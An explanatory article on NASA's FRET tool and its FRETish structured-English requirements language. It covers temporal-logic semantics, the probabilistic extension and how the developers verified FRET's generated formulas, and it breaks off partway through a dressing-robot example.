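# Anastasia Mavridou, the FRET tool and the FRETish requirements language

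## Why NASA built a tool for writing requirements

FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool) is an open-source program from NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Engineers use it to write requirements in FRETish, a restricted form of English in which each sentence has one fixed meaning. FRET turns each sentence into a logical formula that other software can check. Anastasia Mavridou, who works at Ames for the contractor KBR, is one of its main developers. According to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a paper on robots that help people get dressed, engineers have applied FRET in aerospace, robotics and medical devices.

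A requirement is a statement of what a system, or one component of it, must do. In safety-critical engineering, where a failure can kill people, teams write the requirements early and then check nearly everything else against them. The best-known example is DO-178C, the airborne software standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. Under it, developers refine high-level requirements into detailed ones and then into code, and they keep records that trace each piece of code to its requirement. Testers derive test cases from the requirements, not the code, so any code those tests don't reach needs an explanation, because a requirement may be missing or the code may not belong there. In *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues cite DO-178C and its formal methods supplement, DO-333, for the general duty to verify that development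 has preserved the requirements.

A flaw in a requirement therefore carries over into everything built from it. Programmers can implement the requirement as they understood it, testers can confirm that they did, and the aircraft can still do something nobody wanted. Slides by Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues for *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* cite a 2016 NASA survey that lists incomplete, misunderstood and contradictory requirements among the bugs engineers found in models and automatically generated code.

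Most requirements are written in plain English because customers, managers and programmers can all read it. But English is often ambiguous, especially about time, and a verification program can't check a sentence that has several possible meanings.

### One autopilot requirement, three readings

In the 2019 slides *Formalizing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, Mavridou works through a requirement from one of ten test problems that Lockheed Martin published for evaluating verification tools. The problem concerns a simplified autopilot that has to keep an aircraft safe near hazardous obstacles, using a pullup as its safety manoeuvre. The requirement begins "Exceeding sensor limits shall latch an autopilot pullup" and then sets two conditions. The pilot must not be in control (the variable *standby* is false), and the system must be working normally (*supported* is true and *apfail* is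 false).

Mavridou removes some of the clutter by combining the conditions into a single variable, *autopilot*, which is true when *standby* and *apfail* are false and *supported* is true. Another variable, *limits*, is true when a sensor reading is out of range. The requirement is then that *pullup* must latch when *limits* and *autopilot* are true.

The requirement leaves open exactly when the pullup must come on. Software of this kind runs in short steps, reading its inputs and setting its outputs at each one. Mavridou and colleagues first took the requirement to mean that the pullup comes on at the same step at which the limits are exceeded (the same-step reading). On rereading the text, they thought that the pullup might be due one step later (the next-step reading). Hamza Bourbouh (2019), in slides also titled *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis*, asked whether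 the autopilot has to stay active while the pullup latches. If it does, there is also a still-engaged reading.

Lockheed Martin had supplied a model of the autopilot in Simulink, a graphical tool for building and simulating control systems, so the NASA team could test each reading against it. Mavridou reports that the model satisfied none of the three readings.

The model did none of these things. The team used Kind 2, a model checker (a program that searches for a run of a model that violates a given formula). For the version with a one-step delay, Kind 2 found a run in which *limits* became true twice but the pullup came on only the first time. After simulating that case, Mavridou and colleagues worked out that the pullup latched only if *limits* had been true at the previous step and false for at least three steps before that. They wrote a weaker requirement to match, and Kind 2 proved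 that the model satisfied it.

That proof establishes what the model does, but not what Lockheed Martin's engineers wanted. Ignoring a second alarm that arrives soon after the first could be a sensible filter against a flickering sensor or a dangerous bug, and the English sentence doesn't make clear which. The sentence also uses the verb "latch", which in engineering usually means that a signal stays on once set, but neither of the two versions in Mavridou and colleagues' paper requires the pullup to stay on.

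The example is not unusual. In the 2024 talk *Let's speak FRETish*, Mavridou showed six requirements from the same autopilot problem. Five of them tell the autopilot to change from one named state to another under some condition, for instance from TRANSITION to STANDBY when the pilot is in control. Mavridou asked two questions that can't be answered from the English wording: whether the requirement applies every time the condition holds or only when it becomes true, and whether the system must react instantly or within some time limit.

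### Traces and temporal logic

To say exactly how the readings differ, one needs a way to talk about a system's behaviour over time. A trace is a record of one run of a system, with the value of every variable at each timepoint, a timepoint being one step of the run. Here is a short one for the autopilot:

| Timepoint | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *autopilot* | true | true | false | false |
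| *limits* | false | true | false | false |
| *pullup* | false | false | true | false |

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a logic for statements about traces. It takes the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "implies") and adds operators that refer to other timepoints. Mavridou's slides define four that look forward from the present:

| Operator | True at a timepoint when | Example | On the trace above |
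|---|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ holds at the next timepoint | X *pullup* | true at timepoint 1 |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later timepoint | F *pullup* | true at timepoint 0 |
| G φ (always) | φ holds now and at every later timepoint | G ¬*limits* | false at timepoint 0, true at timepoint 2 |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every timepoint before that | *autopilot* U *pullup* | true at timepoint 0 |

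A trace satisfies a formula of this kind if the formula is true at the trace's first timepoint. The autopilot readings now become:

- same-step: G((*limits* ∧ *autopilot*) → *pullup*)
- next-step: G((*limits* ∧ *autopilot*) → X *pullup*)
- still-engaged: G((*limits* ∧ *autopilot*) → X(*autopilot* ∧ *pullup*))

On the trace above, the same-step formula is false because at timepoint 1 the limits are exceeded and the autopilot is active, but there is no pullup. The next-step formula is true because the pullup occurs at timepoint 2. The still-engaged formula is false because the autopilot is no longer active by then.

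Even the still-engaged reading can be formalized in two ways. As written here, it says that the autopilot must be active and a pullup must occur at the next step. One could equally treat the active autopilot as a precondition, G((*limits* ∧ *autopilot* ∧ X *autopilot*) → X *pullup*), so that nothing is required of the system once the autopilot has disengaged. The trace satisfies that formula. The NASA team's own attempts include both choices. A FRETish sentence on Mavridou's slides makes the active autopilot part of what the system must ensure, while the delayed version in the paper makes it a condition.

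### Why engineers don't write the formulas themselves

An engineer could learn to read these short formulas in an afternoon, but more complicated requirements need much longer ones. For example, a requirement might say that in a certain mode (a named state of operation, such as "roll hold"), once a condition becomes true, the system must maintain some response for the rest of that mode. That takes one sentence in English, but the formula for it in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, 2020) runs to more than a dozen lines of nested brackets.

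Specialists make such mistakes too. When Mavridou and colleagues coded a time-limited version of "once", an operator that looks backward along the trace, their definition left out the last step of the interval. They found the mistake through automated tests and remarked that they had missed it despite their deep knowledge of these operators. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), a paper on checking robots while they run, repeats two complaints found throughout the FRET literature, that formal notations are unintuitive and that requirements about time are subtle. Mavridou had concluded in 2019 that it is unrealistic to expect developers to write requirements in mathematical notation, however ambiguous the alternative.

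Even when a formula is correct, someone still has to link each name in it, such as *limits*, to a particular signal in the Simulink model. In the NASA team's experience, the people who write requirements and the people who build models rarely use the same names.

### What FRET's makers set out to do

*Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, 2020), which presented the tool's first release, gives three aims for FRET: to make formal requirements as natural and intuitive as possible to write, understand and debug; to connect smoothly to powerful analysis tools that others had built; and to help users correct their requirements when the analysis found a problem, as had happened to the team with the pullup.

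FRET opens on a dashboard that summarises the state of each project and shows its requirements as a hierarchy. The hierarchy only organises the requirements; placing one under another creates no logical link between them. Users write each requirement in a separate window, where an editor on the left colours the parts of the sentence, called fields, as they type. They can keep the original English in a comment box. A help panel on the right gives guidance and examples for each field and, once the sentence is complete, shows an explanation of its meaning in words, a diagram and the formulas.

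Six people wrote the 2020 paper. Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Tom Pressburger worked for NASA, while Mavridou, Julian Rhein, Johann Schumann and Nija Shi worked at Ames through KBR. David Bushnell and Tanja de Jong had worked on early prototypes. NASA's System-Wide Safety project, part of its aeronautics programme, funded the work. By 2024 Mavridou listed the team as Andreas Katis, herself, Pressburger, Schumann and Khanh Trinh, with Giannakopoulou, Bushnell and Shi as alumni.

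Mavridou has mainly worked on connecting requirements to the things they describe, as first author of the papers that tie FRET to Simulink models, and later on leading the extension of FRETish to requirements that contain probabilities. Mavridou's employer has stayed the same apart from the company name. The 2019 slides list it as SGT, a KBR company, and a NASA record of a seminar, Mavridou (2023), *Formal Requirements Elicitation With Fret*, lists it as KBR in Houston.

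FRET became open source around the end of 2019. In 2020, Giannakopoulou and colleagues mentioned its "recent open sourcing" and said that only teams at Ames and outside collaborators had used it until then. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the present GitHub repository to 26 November 2019, but *Bridging the Gap* gives an older address, so the code may have been public slightly earlier.

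The current release of FRET is version 3.0. NASA's *FRET* page on GitHub has a 2025 copyright notice and lists the software under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including commercially. Earlier versions came under the NASA Open Source Agreement, the agency's own licence. According to Mavridou's announcement, *Announcing NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) v3.0!*, the main additions are the probability field and automatic test case generation, and the project has begun to accept code from outside contributors.

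### Earlier requirements languages

The idea of restricting English for this purpose was not new. Many companies manage their requirements in IBM's DOORS, which records each requirement's text and its dependencies on others, but the text is still plain English with no formal meaning attached. FRET does a different job and can be used alongside such tools. The *FRET* page in the documentation for Space ROS, a version of the Robot Operating System meant for spacecraft, recommends FRET for formalising and analysing requirements and Doorstop, a separate open-source program, for tracking them.

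Giannakopoulou and colleagues name two main models for the structure of a FRETish sentence, besides temporal logic. The first is the Specification Pattern System, which Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published in 1999. It catalogues properties that engineers often need, such as "this never happens" or "this always leads to that", and gives a formula for each, with variants for different parts of a run, such as before or after some event. FRETish has a field for these parts, called the scope. The second is the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, or EARS, which Alistair Mavin and colleagues developed at Rolls-Royce. It is a small set of sentence templates with words like "while" and "when" in fixed positions. EARS makes English more regular but doesn't give it a formal meaning. FRETish sentences keep much the same order, with the circumstances first, then the component, the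 word "shall" and the response.

Other tools had already combined restricted English with logic. SpeAR is probably the most similar to FRET. Its users write requirements in a restricted language based on past-time temporal logic, and it can check whether a desired property follows from them. General Electric's ASSERT requires more of its users, who describe the concepts of their domain in one controlled language and then use another to write requirements as assignments of values to the variables the system controls. In STIMULUS, a commercial product, users assemble requirements from stock phrases, and the tool displays example behaviours that satisfy them. An unwanted behaviour can reveal a badly written requirement.

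According to its developers, FRET mainly added openness and a wider range of uses. They wanted a free platform that others could extend, with a language made of separate parts so that options could be added without starting again. FRET produces formulas about both the future and the past, because different analysis tools need different ones. It also links the names in a requirement to signals in a Simulink model, a step for which Mavridou and colleagues found no counterpart in SpeAR or STIMULUS. SPIDER, an older tool that builds restricted English sentences from a configurable grammar, did connect requirements to models in the design notation UML, and FRET's developers claim only that their link to Simulink is more elaborate. All these comparisons come from FRET's developers, date from about 2020 and rest on descriptions of the rival tools. Neither paper reports a test of whether people were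 more successful with FRET or a competitor on the same requirements.

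## The parts of a FRETish sentence and what they mean

Giannakopoulou and colleagues introduce the language with another requirement from the Lockheed Martin test problems, this time for an autopilot that controls an aircraft's roll. In roll hold mode, the autopilot should be engaged and no other lateral mode (a mode that steers the aircraft left or right) should be active. In FRETish the requirement becomes:

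`in roll_hold mode RollAutopilot shall always satisfy autopilot_engaged & no_other_lateral_mode`

The "&" means "and". A FRETish sentence has up to seven fields in a nearly fixed order, and this one uses five of them.

| Field | In this sentence | What the writer decides | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| scope | in roll_hold mode | during which part of a run the requirement applies | no |
| condition | (none) | what triggers the response | no |
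| component | RollAutopilot | which part of the system must comply | yes |
| shall | shall | nothing; the word is fixed | yes |
| probability | (none) | how likely the timed response must be | no |
| timing | always | when the response must hold | no |
| response | satisfy autopilot_engaged & no_other_lateral_mode | what must be true | yes |

The component is a name. The response consists of "satisfy" and a Boolean expression, which is true or false at each timepoint. Expressions can contain arithmetic, comparisons and "if ... then". Pressburger (2022), in *FRET Tutorial*, also lists a few functions that depend on other timepoints, such as `persisted(4, high_temperature)` for a temperature that has stayed high.

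### Scope

Without a scope, a requirement applies to the whole run. The other seven scope options tie it to a mode. The definitions below follow *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025), and the examples paraphrase Pressburger's.

| Scope | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| none (global) | applies throughout the run | a count is never negative |
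| in M | applies while mode M is active | in landing mode, the speed eventually drops |
| not in M | applies while M is not active | outside initialization mode, the system always accepts commands |
| before M | applies until M first begins | before energized mode, the indicator stays off |
| after M | applies once M has ended | after boot mode, the system immediately asks for a password |
| only in M | forbids the behaviour outside M | the landing gear comes down only in landing mode |
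| only before M | forbids the behaviour from the start of M | people can touch the device only before energized mode |
| only after M | forbids the behaviour until M has ended | the device fires only after arming mode |

The "only" options are easy to misread. `Only in landing mode shall the system eventually satisfy landing_gear_down` forbids lowering the gear outside landing mode, but it doesn't require the gear to be lowered in landing mode, which takes a separate requirement. If "always" replaced "eventually", the sentence would forbid only keeping the gear down for an entire period outside landing mode, so a pilot could still lower it briefly in cruise.

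A system can also enter the same mode more than once. In Mavridou and colleagues' formulas, "after M" begins when M ends for the first time and lasts for the rest of the run. So a requirement that applies after boot mode still applies if the system reboots.

### Upon and whenever

A condition triggers the response within the scope. Mavridou asked whether the autopilot requirements apply every time a condition holds or only when it becomes true. FRETish has a separate word for each case. An "upon" condition triggers the response when it changes from false to true, or at the start of the scope if it is already true. A "whenever" condition triggers the response at every timepoint where it is true.

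Take a condition *c* and a response *r*, with 1 for true and 0 for false. After timepoint 5, *c* stays false.

| Timepoint | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *r* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "upon *c*" triggers | | yes | | | | yes |
| "whenever *c*" triggers | | yes | yes | yes | | yes |

With the timing "immediately", *r* must be true at each trigger. The trace satisfies `upon c the system shall immediately satisfy r`, because *r* is true at timepoints 1 and 5. It violates the version with "whenever", because *c* is still true at timepoints 2 and 3 but *r* is false. In temporal logic, the "whenever" version is G(*c* → *r*), which has the same form as the same-step reading of the pullup requirement.

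The words "when", "where" and "if" all mean "upon", which may surprise a writer who expects "if" to mean "whenever". Pressburger's tutorial gives the example of an autopilot that should maintain altitude whenever the pilot has selected altitude hold. A natural first attempt is `if altitude_hold the autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude`, but this means that once the pilot selects altitude hold, the autopilot must maintain altitude from then on, even after the pilot switches altitude hold off. Pressburger's correction moves the "if" into the response: `the autopilot shall always satisfy if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude`.

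That was the usual workaround before "whenever" was added to FRET with the extension for probabilities. It works for a response that is due at once, but not for one that may come later. If *c* becomes true and stays true forever, "upon *c* ... eventually" requires only a single response, while "whenever *c* ... eventually" requires another response after every timepoint, however late, so *r* must keep recurring. According to Mavridou and colleagues, FRET could not express such "infinitely often" requirements before.

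### Timing

The timing field specifies when the response must hold, counting from the trigger, or from the start of the scope if the sentence has no condition. In this table, the count starts at timepoint 0.

| Timing | The response must be true |
|---|---|
| immediately | at timepoint 0 |
| at the next timepoint | at timepoint 1 |
| always | at every timepoint to the end of the scope |
| never | at no timepoint in the scope |
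| eventually | at one or more timepoints in the scope |
| within N ticks | at one or more timepoints from 0 to N |
| for N ticks | at every timepoint from 0 to N |
| after N ticks | at timepoint N+1, and at none from 0 to N |
| until S | at every timepoint before S becomes true |
| before S | at one or more timepoints before S becomes true |

If the stop condition S never comes true, "until" requires the response to hold for the rest of the scope, while "before" requires nothing. For instance, a rule that the crew must complete a checklist before take-off doesn't oblige them to complete it if the aircraft never takes off.

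In ordinary English, "after ten seconds" usually means at some point later than that. In FRETish, it means that the response must hold at the ten-second point and must not hold before then. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* includes this requirement, which Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) wrote for a lung ventilator: `when off System shall after 15 minutes satisfy !resumeVentilation`, where "!" means "not". By this definition, *resumeVentilation* must be true throughout the first 15 minutes. That makes sense if the variable means that the ventilator can resume, but not if it means that the ventilator is resuming.

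If a writer omits the timing, it defaults to "eventually", which is weak. In *FRETting about Requirements*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021) began with an English requirement that an aircraft engine controller meet its control objectives under sensor faults while it tracks the pilot's commands. Their first FRETish version had no timing field, so under a literal reading, a controller would comply even if it met the objectives only once, an hour after the fault began. The team later added more detailed requirements with "until" timings.

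### Requirements for software that learns

A run either satisfies or violates a requirement built from these fields. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns*, argue that this is not enough for systems with machine learning. Traditional control software works in a narrow, well-defined environment and usually behaves predictably, so engineers can expect a yes or no answer to whether it meets a requirement. Learned components and unpredictable surroundings bring uncertainty, which engineers often express as a probability, for example by requiring a robot to identify rocks with 80% accuracy.

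The argument is based on real requirements that Farrell, Mavridou and Schumann (2023) first described in *Exploring Requirements for Software that Learns*. Some came from published work on TaxiNet, a neural network that uses camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's position relative to the runway's centreline. Others came from the developers of R-RAV, a similar project at NASA Ames. The researchers also manually analysed 770 requirements from missions and industrial projects that use AI components, and reduced them to 14 patterns with the project details removed. (Mavridou's 2024 slides give 13.) One pattern requires the software to estimate a parameter to within a given margin at a given level of confidence, and another requires it to achieve a certain average value.

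In the 2024 talk, Mavridou described four characteristics of such requirements: a level of confidence, a rate of correct answers, an average over repeated trials, and robustness to small changes in the input. Not all of these requirements involve uncertainty. For example, the R-RAV network must output an angle between −90 and 90 degrees, which classic FRETish can express with "always".

Mavridou and colleagues report that most of the requirements they collected use probabilities, but their count is broad. It includes, for example, a minimum accuracy on training and test data, which is a proportion of images, whereas FRET's new field bounds the chance that something happens during a run. The review is good evidence that requirements for learning systems must deal with uncertainty, but weaker evidence that this one field is enough.

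Probabilities can also be ambiguous in English. One TaxiNet requirement is that the aircraft stay within a certain distance of the centreline, with a separate note that this must hold 95% of the time. That could mean at 95% of the timepoints in each run, or at every timepoint in 95% of runs. A FRETish sentence with `with probability >= 0.95 always` has the second meaning.

### Where the probability goes

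The probability field consists of "with probability", a comparison sign and a number from 0 to 1. Mavridou's slides include the example `The rover shall with probability < 0.01 eventually satisfy battery_depleted`. FRET translates such sentences into PCTL*, a temporal logic with an operator P for probabilities. This one becomes P<0.01[F *battery_depleted*], which is true if the chance that the battery ever runs out is below 1%.

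Mavridou and colleagues considered three places for the probability field. Putting it directly before the response would have had no useful effect, because the response is either true or false at any given timepoint, so its probability is 1 or 0.

Putting the field at the start of the sentence would have applied the bound to the whole requirement, including the condition. Suppose a robot must raise an alarm after it meets an obstacle, with probability at least 0.9, but obstacles appear in only 5% of runs and the alarm never works. The formula would then be P≥0.9[G(*obstacle* → F *alarm*)]. The robot would pass because 95% of runs have no obstacle and so nothing to violate, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction.

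The developers therefore put the field just before the timing, so that it covers only the timing and the response. The core of the formula becomes G(*obstacle* → P≥0.9[F *alarm*]), and the robot fails the requirement because the chance of an alarm after an obstacle is zero. If a sentence has neither scope nor condition, the bound still covers the whole requirement.

The bound applies separately at each trigger, so it sets no limit for the run as a whole. A detector that catches each runway incursion with probability 0.99 satisfies a bound of 0.99, but it has only about a 37% chance of catching all of 100 independent incursions.

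### How many requirements fit

Mavridou and colleagues tested the extended language on 391 requirements from four sources. They left out any that PCTL* can't express, such as those about long-run averages or accumulated costs, so the results show how much of what PCTL* can express is also covered by FRETish.

| Source | Requirements | Expressible in FRETish |
|---|---|---|
| Lars Grunske's 2008 survey of industrial requirements, mainly in transport and defence | 133 | 108 |
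| Papers that cite the survey | 199 | 175 |
| Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection of models and properties | 38 | 30 |
| RTX, the aerospace group that includes Pratt & Whitney and Raytheon | 21 | 21 |

FRETish could express 313 of the 370 requirements from public sources and 334 of all 391, or about 85%. Most of the other 57 needed temporal features FRET had always lacked: an "until" with a deadline, a time window that doesn't start immediately, or one temporal operator inside another. The paper's summary gives 44 of these, but its counts for the separate sources add up to 49. Of the remaining eight, four needed one probability inside another and four a certainty (P≥1) inside a looser bound.

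The RTX requirements concern a system that combines conventional sensors and neural networks to help an aircraft taxi, take off and land. Two of the 21 requirements contain no probability. Another gives the probability in English as "greater than 0.99%", which became 0.9999 in FRETish. The researchers spent about 30 hours over several months checking with RTX that the formulas matched the intended meaning. Their contact there already knew formal logic, and one of the paper's authors works at RTX. This is good evidence that FRETish could express what RTX wanted, but it doesn't show that ordinary engineers could have written the sentences unaided. The RTX contact considered the learning period short but thought that conditions and modes required more than a beginner's intuition.

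A template key is the combination of options that determines the form of a requirement's formula. Classic FRET had 160 keys, which combined eight scopes, two condition options (present or absent) and ten timings. The paper gives a new total of 560, which adds 80 keys in the classic language and 320 in its probabilistic extension. The 334 requirements used only 43 keys, and about 70% of the requirements used just five of those. "Whenever" appeared in 34 requirements.

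Only 14 requirements had a scope, and half of those came from RTX. The RTX contact found the low number surprising because modes are common in control software. The public sources may therefore not reflect what engineers need. In the four case studies by Farrell and colleagues, 76 of 211 FRETish requirements had a scope, nearly all of them for the lung ventilator.

### What users could not write

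FRETish has no quantifiers, the logical terms for "every" and "some". The engine controller has four sensors, and the same fault rule applies to each. Farrell and colleagues wrote `sensorValue(S)` and let S stand for any of the four, which they admit is a slight abuse of notation. FRET does not give S this meaning. In seven requirements for an inspection rover, they used placeholder variables and added the quantifiers by hand to the code that FRET exported.

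Mode changes are also awkward to express. A writer can begin a sentence with "in nominal mode", but FRETish has no built-in way to state in the response that the system must switch to another mode. Farrell and colleagues work around this by tracking the mode in an ordinary variable, as in `if sys_mode = modeX System shall eventually satisfy sys_mode = modeY`. This is precise but reads less like English, and they would like FRET to provide such a variable.

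The engine controller team also wanted a way to mark when a response changes a variable. In one of their requirements, *observedThrust* has one value in the condition and another in the response, but the wording doesn't make clear that the controller is supposed to change it. Their industrial partner asked for a way to express timing inside conditions. The functions in Pressburger's tutorial, such as *persisted*, partly meet this need.

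FRETish cannot yet express time windows that start later than now. For example, one requirement in Grunske's survey limits the probability that a queueing network becomes full between 0.5 and 2 time units from the start. Neither existing option fits, because "within 2" would include the first half unit and "after N" specifies a single timepoint. Mavridou and colleagues plan to add such windows.

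## How FRET turns a sentence into logic and explains it back

FRET's formulas exist before anyone types a requirement. When a user finishes a sentence, the program looks up the stored formula for that kind of sentence and inserts the user's variables. A short requirement from *Plenty to FRET About* shows the steps. A robot that is helping someone to dress must stop as soon as it loses track of the person:

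`Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped`

First, a parser splits the sentence into fields. It finds an "upon" condition and the timing "immediately", but no scope or probability. This combination is the template key. Giannakopoulou and colleagues give the key of the roll-hold requirement as [in, null, always], where "null" marks an omitted condition. In the same notation, the robot's key is [null, regular, immediately], where "regular" is the developers' name for an "upon" condition. The key leaves out the component because it doesn't affect the formula.

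FRET looks up the key in a file that holds ready-made formulas for every key. The formulas contain placeholders, such as COND for the condition and RES for the response. FRET replaces COND with *loss_of_user_tracking* and RES with *motion_stopped*, then displays the result. Mavridou and colleagues report that this typically takes milliseconds.

### Building the stored formulas

An algorithm assembles each stored formula from the options in its key, always in the order timing, probability, condition, scope. A new timing needs one new rule, which combines with all the existing conditions and scopes. If the developers had written the formulas for all 560 keys by hand, every new option would have required dozens more. Mavridou and colleagues still derived and reviewed more than 150 formulas by hand while designing the version with probabilities.

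In the robot's requirement, *c* stands for the condition and *r* for the response. The timing "immediately" contributes *r*, while "at the next timepoint" would contribute X *r* and "eventually" would contribute F *r*. The requirement specifies no probability, so the next step is to handle the condition.

For an "upon" condition, the formula must detect when *c* becomes true. A formula about the future can't look back to see whether *c* was false a moment ago, so it has to spot the change one timepoint early, when *c* is false now and true next: ¬*c* ∧ X *c*. The response is then due at the next timepoint, when *c* becomes true. This must hold throughout the run, which gives

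G((¬*c* ∧ X *c*) → X *r*)

This formula misses one case. Suppose the robot has already lost track of the person when the run begins, and never finds them again. Then *c* is true from timepoint 0 onwards and never changes from false to true, so the formula is satisfied even if the robot never stops moving. The algorithm therefore adds a second part, *c* → *r*. It has no G in front, so it applies only at timepoint 0. The complete formula is

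G((¬*c* ∧ X *c*) → X *r*) ∧ (*c* → *r*)

This is the formula FRET generated for the dressing robot, apart from the variable names and some brackets. The sentence has no scope, so the algorithm adds nothing more.

### Adding a mode

A mode confines the requirement to intervals. For "in *m*", an interval's right endpoint is the last timepoint of the mode, where *m* ∧ X ¬*m* is true. As with conditions, the algorithm detects the left endpoint one timepoint early, by looking for ¬*m* ∧ X *m*, and needs a second part for a run that starts in the mode.

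The roll-hold requirement has the timing "always". Let *s* stand for its response and *end* for *m* ∧ X ¬*m*. One more operator is useful here: *end* R *s* ("release") means that *s* holds up to and including the first timepoint at which *end* is true, or forever if *end* is never true. In simplified form, the algorithm produces

G((¬*m* ∧ X *m*) → X(*end* R *s*)) ∧ (*m* → (*end* R *s*))

The much shorter G(*m* → *s*) would be enough for this sentence. But the general method also has to handle timings such as "eventually", where the endpoints matter because the response must occur at least once in each interval.

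Endpoints can also cancel a deadline. In *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements*, Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022) use the example of an aircraft that must, in flight mode, raise a warning within three seconds of coming too close to another aircraft. Under their definition of "within", the aircraft does not have to raise the warning if flight mode ends before the three seconds are up.

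### Adding a probability

A probability bound goes around the timing and response before the algorithm deals with the condition. One of the RTX requirements, with a variable renamed for readability, is

`whenever incursion RunwayIntrusionDetector shall with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks satisfy incursionDetected`

The timing gives F≤10 *incursionDetected*, meaning that detection happens within 10 timepoints. The bound turns this into P>0.9999[F≤10 *incursionDetected*], and "whenever" adds G(*incursion* → ...). What remains is a statement about a single run, and PCTL* can only judge such a statement through its probability. The algorithm therefore wraps everything in a final P≥1, which requires the whole to hold with probability 1:

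P≥1[G(*incursion* → P>0.9999[F≤10 *incursionDetected*])]

### Looking backward instead

For sentences without probabilities, FRET also stores a formula about the past, which the user evaluates at the end of a trace. It uses H for "at every timepoint so far" and Y for "at the previous timepoint". Under a simplified version of Conrad and colleagues' definitions, the robot's requirement becomes H((*c* ∧ ¬Y *c*) → *r*). This formula needs no second part to cover a condition that is true from the start. Timepoint 0 has no previous timepoint, so Y *c* is false there and the condition counts as newly true.

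According to *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), FRET translates its past-time formulas into Lustre, a language for systems that run in steps, so that other programs can look for conflicts between requirements. The future-time formulas go to the model checker NuSMV.

### Three explanations for the writer

Few engineers would notice a mistake in the roll-hold formula above, so FRET also explains each sentence in other ways. The first is an English paraphrase, which, like the formula, comes from a stored template that FRET fills in with the user's variables.

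The second is a diagram. For the roll-hold requirement, a grey box marked M represents the periods when the autopilot is in roll hold mode, and the requirement applies only then. A green band across the whole box shows that the response must hold at every timepoint inside.

The third is a simulator, modelled on the signal charts that electronics engineers use. It draws each variable as a line that is high when the variable is true and low when it is false, with another line for the requirement. The user can change a signal at any timepoint, for example by disengaging the autopilot halfway through roll hold mode, and see whether the requirement still holds. To check this, FRET converts the signals into a small state machine and uses NuSMV to check it against the formula. The user is therefore testing the same formula that FRET exports, whereas the paraphrase and the diagram are separate descriptions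 that could in principle disagree with it. Conrad and colleagues found some ambiguities in FRET's visual explanations, and the developers then fixed them.

The RTX contact who tried the probabilistic version found the simulator and the descriptions very helpful with the subtleties of conditions and modes. FRET had no diagrams for probabilistic requirements at that point, and in 2025 Mavridou and colleagues listed the diagrams as future work. Neither Mavridou's announcement of version 3.0 nor NASA's FRET page mentions such diagrams, so they may still be missing.

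### Checking the formulas

An error in a stored formula would affect every requirement with that key, in every project. The developers' first safeguard is automated testing. One program generates example traces, emphasizing awkward cases. A second, called the oracle, uses the definition of the language, not the formula, to determine whether each trace should satisfy a given template. A third evaluates the formula on the same trace, and any disagreement with the oracle points to an error. A fourth checks that the past-time and future-time versions of each formula are equivalent, though only on traces of a fixed length.

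Tests can't cover every trace, so Conrad and colleagues proved the past-time formulas correct. They first defined the meaning of FRETish mathematically. They then used PVS, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that a trace satisfies a requirement under that definition exactly when it satisfies the formula from FRET's algorithm. The proof follows the structure of the algorithm, with one part for each timing and each scope, so they didn't need 160 separate proofs.

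The proof applies to finite traces and predates "whenever" conditions and probabilities. It also depends on the mathematical definition matching the one built into FRET. The researchers tested that match on 10,000 generated cases but did not prove it. The proof covers the algorithm, not the program that users run. In two places, the published description of the algorithm was wrong and the code was right. One mistake involved a mode that never occurs, and the other involved a mode that is already active at timepoint 0, much like the case that required a second part in the robot's formula.

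A probability depends on all the ways a run could go, so single traces are not enough to test the probabilistic formulas. Mavridou and colleagues generated more than 7,000 random models in which each state leads to others with given probabilities. The models have no loops except at the end, so an oracle can list every path and calculate its probability. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then evaluates FRET's formula on the same model. The published pseudocode for the oracle compares each path's probability with the bound on its own, but the P operator adds up the probabilities of all the paths that comply. The pseudocode may therefore leave out a step.

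These tests exposed an error in how the algorithm handled the end of a mode. The algorithm writes its intermediate formulas in SALT, an existing language that compiles into LTL. SALT has two similar settings for an endpoint that might never occur. With "optional", the requirement applies only if the endpoint occurs, and with "weak", it applies either way. The developers had chosen "optional" for the right endpoint, so if an aircraft entered roll hold mode and stayed in it for the rest of the run, the formula would have required nothing of the autopilot. The correct setting there was "weak". "Optional" is correct for the left endpoint, since the requirement shouldn't apply if the mode never begins.

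Mavridou and colleagues remark that someone reading the formulas could easily have missed this because the two versions look so similar. They also prove that the algorithm always finishes and produces a grammatical PCTL* formula, but this would have been true of the version with "optional" too, so the evidence that the probabilistic formulas mean the right thing comes from the testing.

### A correct formula for the wrong sentence

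All these checks compare the formula with the FRETish sentence. They can't show whether the sentence expresses what its writer wanted, and in two examples from the dressing robot it may not.

One original requirement was that the robot listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback. Another was that it stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same FRETish sentence, which requires the feedback to stop once the robot detects speech. That sentence doesn't require the robot to listen, so a robot with a broken microphone would comply, because it would never detect speech.

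The other example concerns probability. The robot was supposed to detect potential collisions "with a high level of accuracy", which the team's domain expert put at 90%. The FRETish version is

`whenever potential_robot_user_collision Robot shall with probability >= 0.9 immediately satisfy collision_detected`

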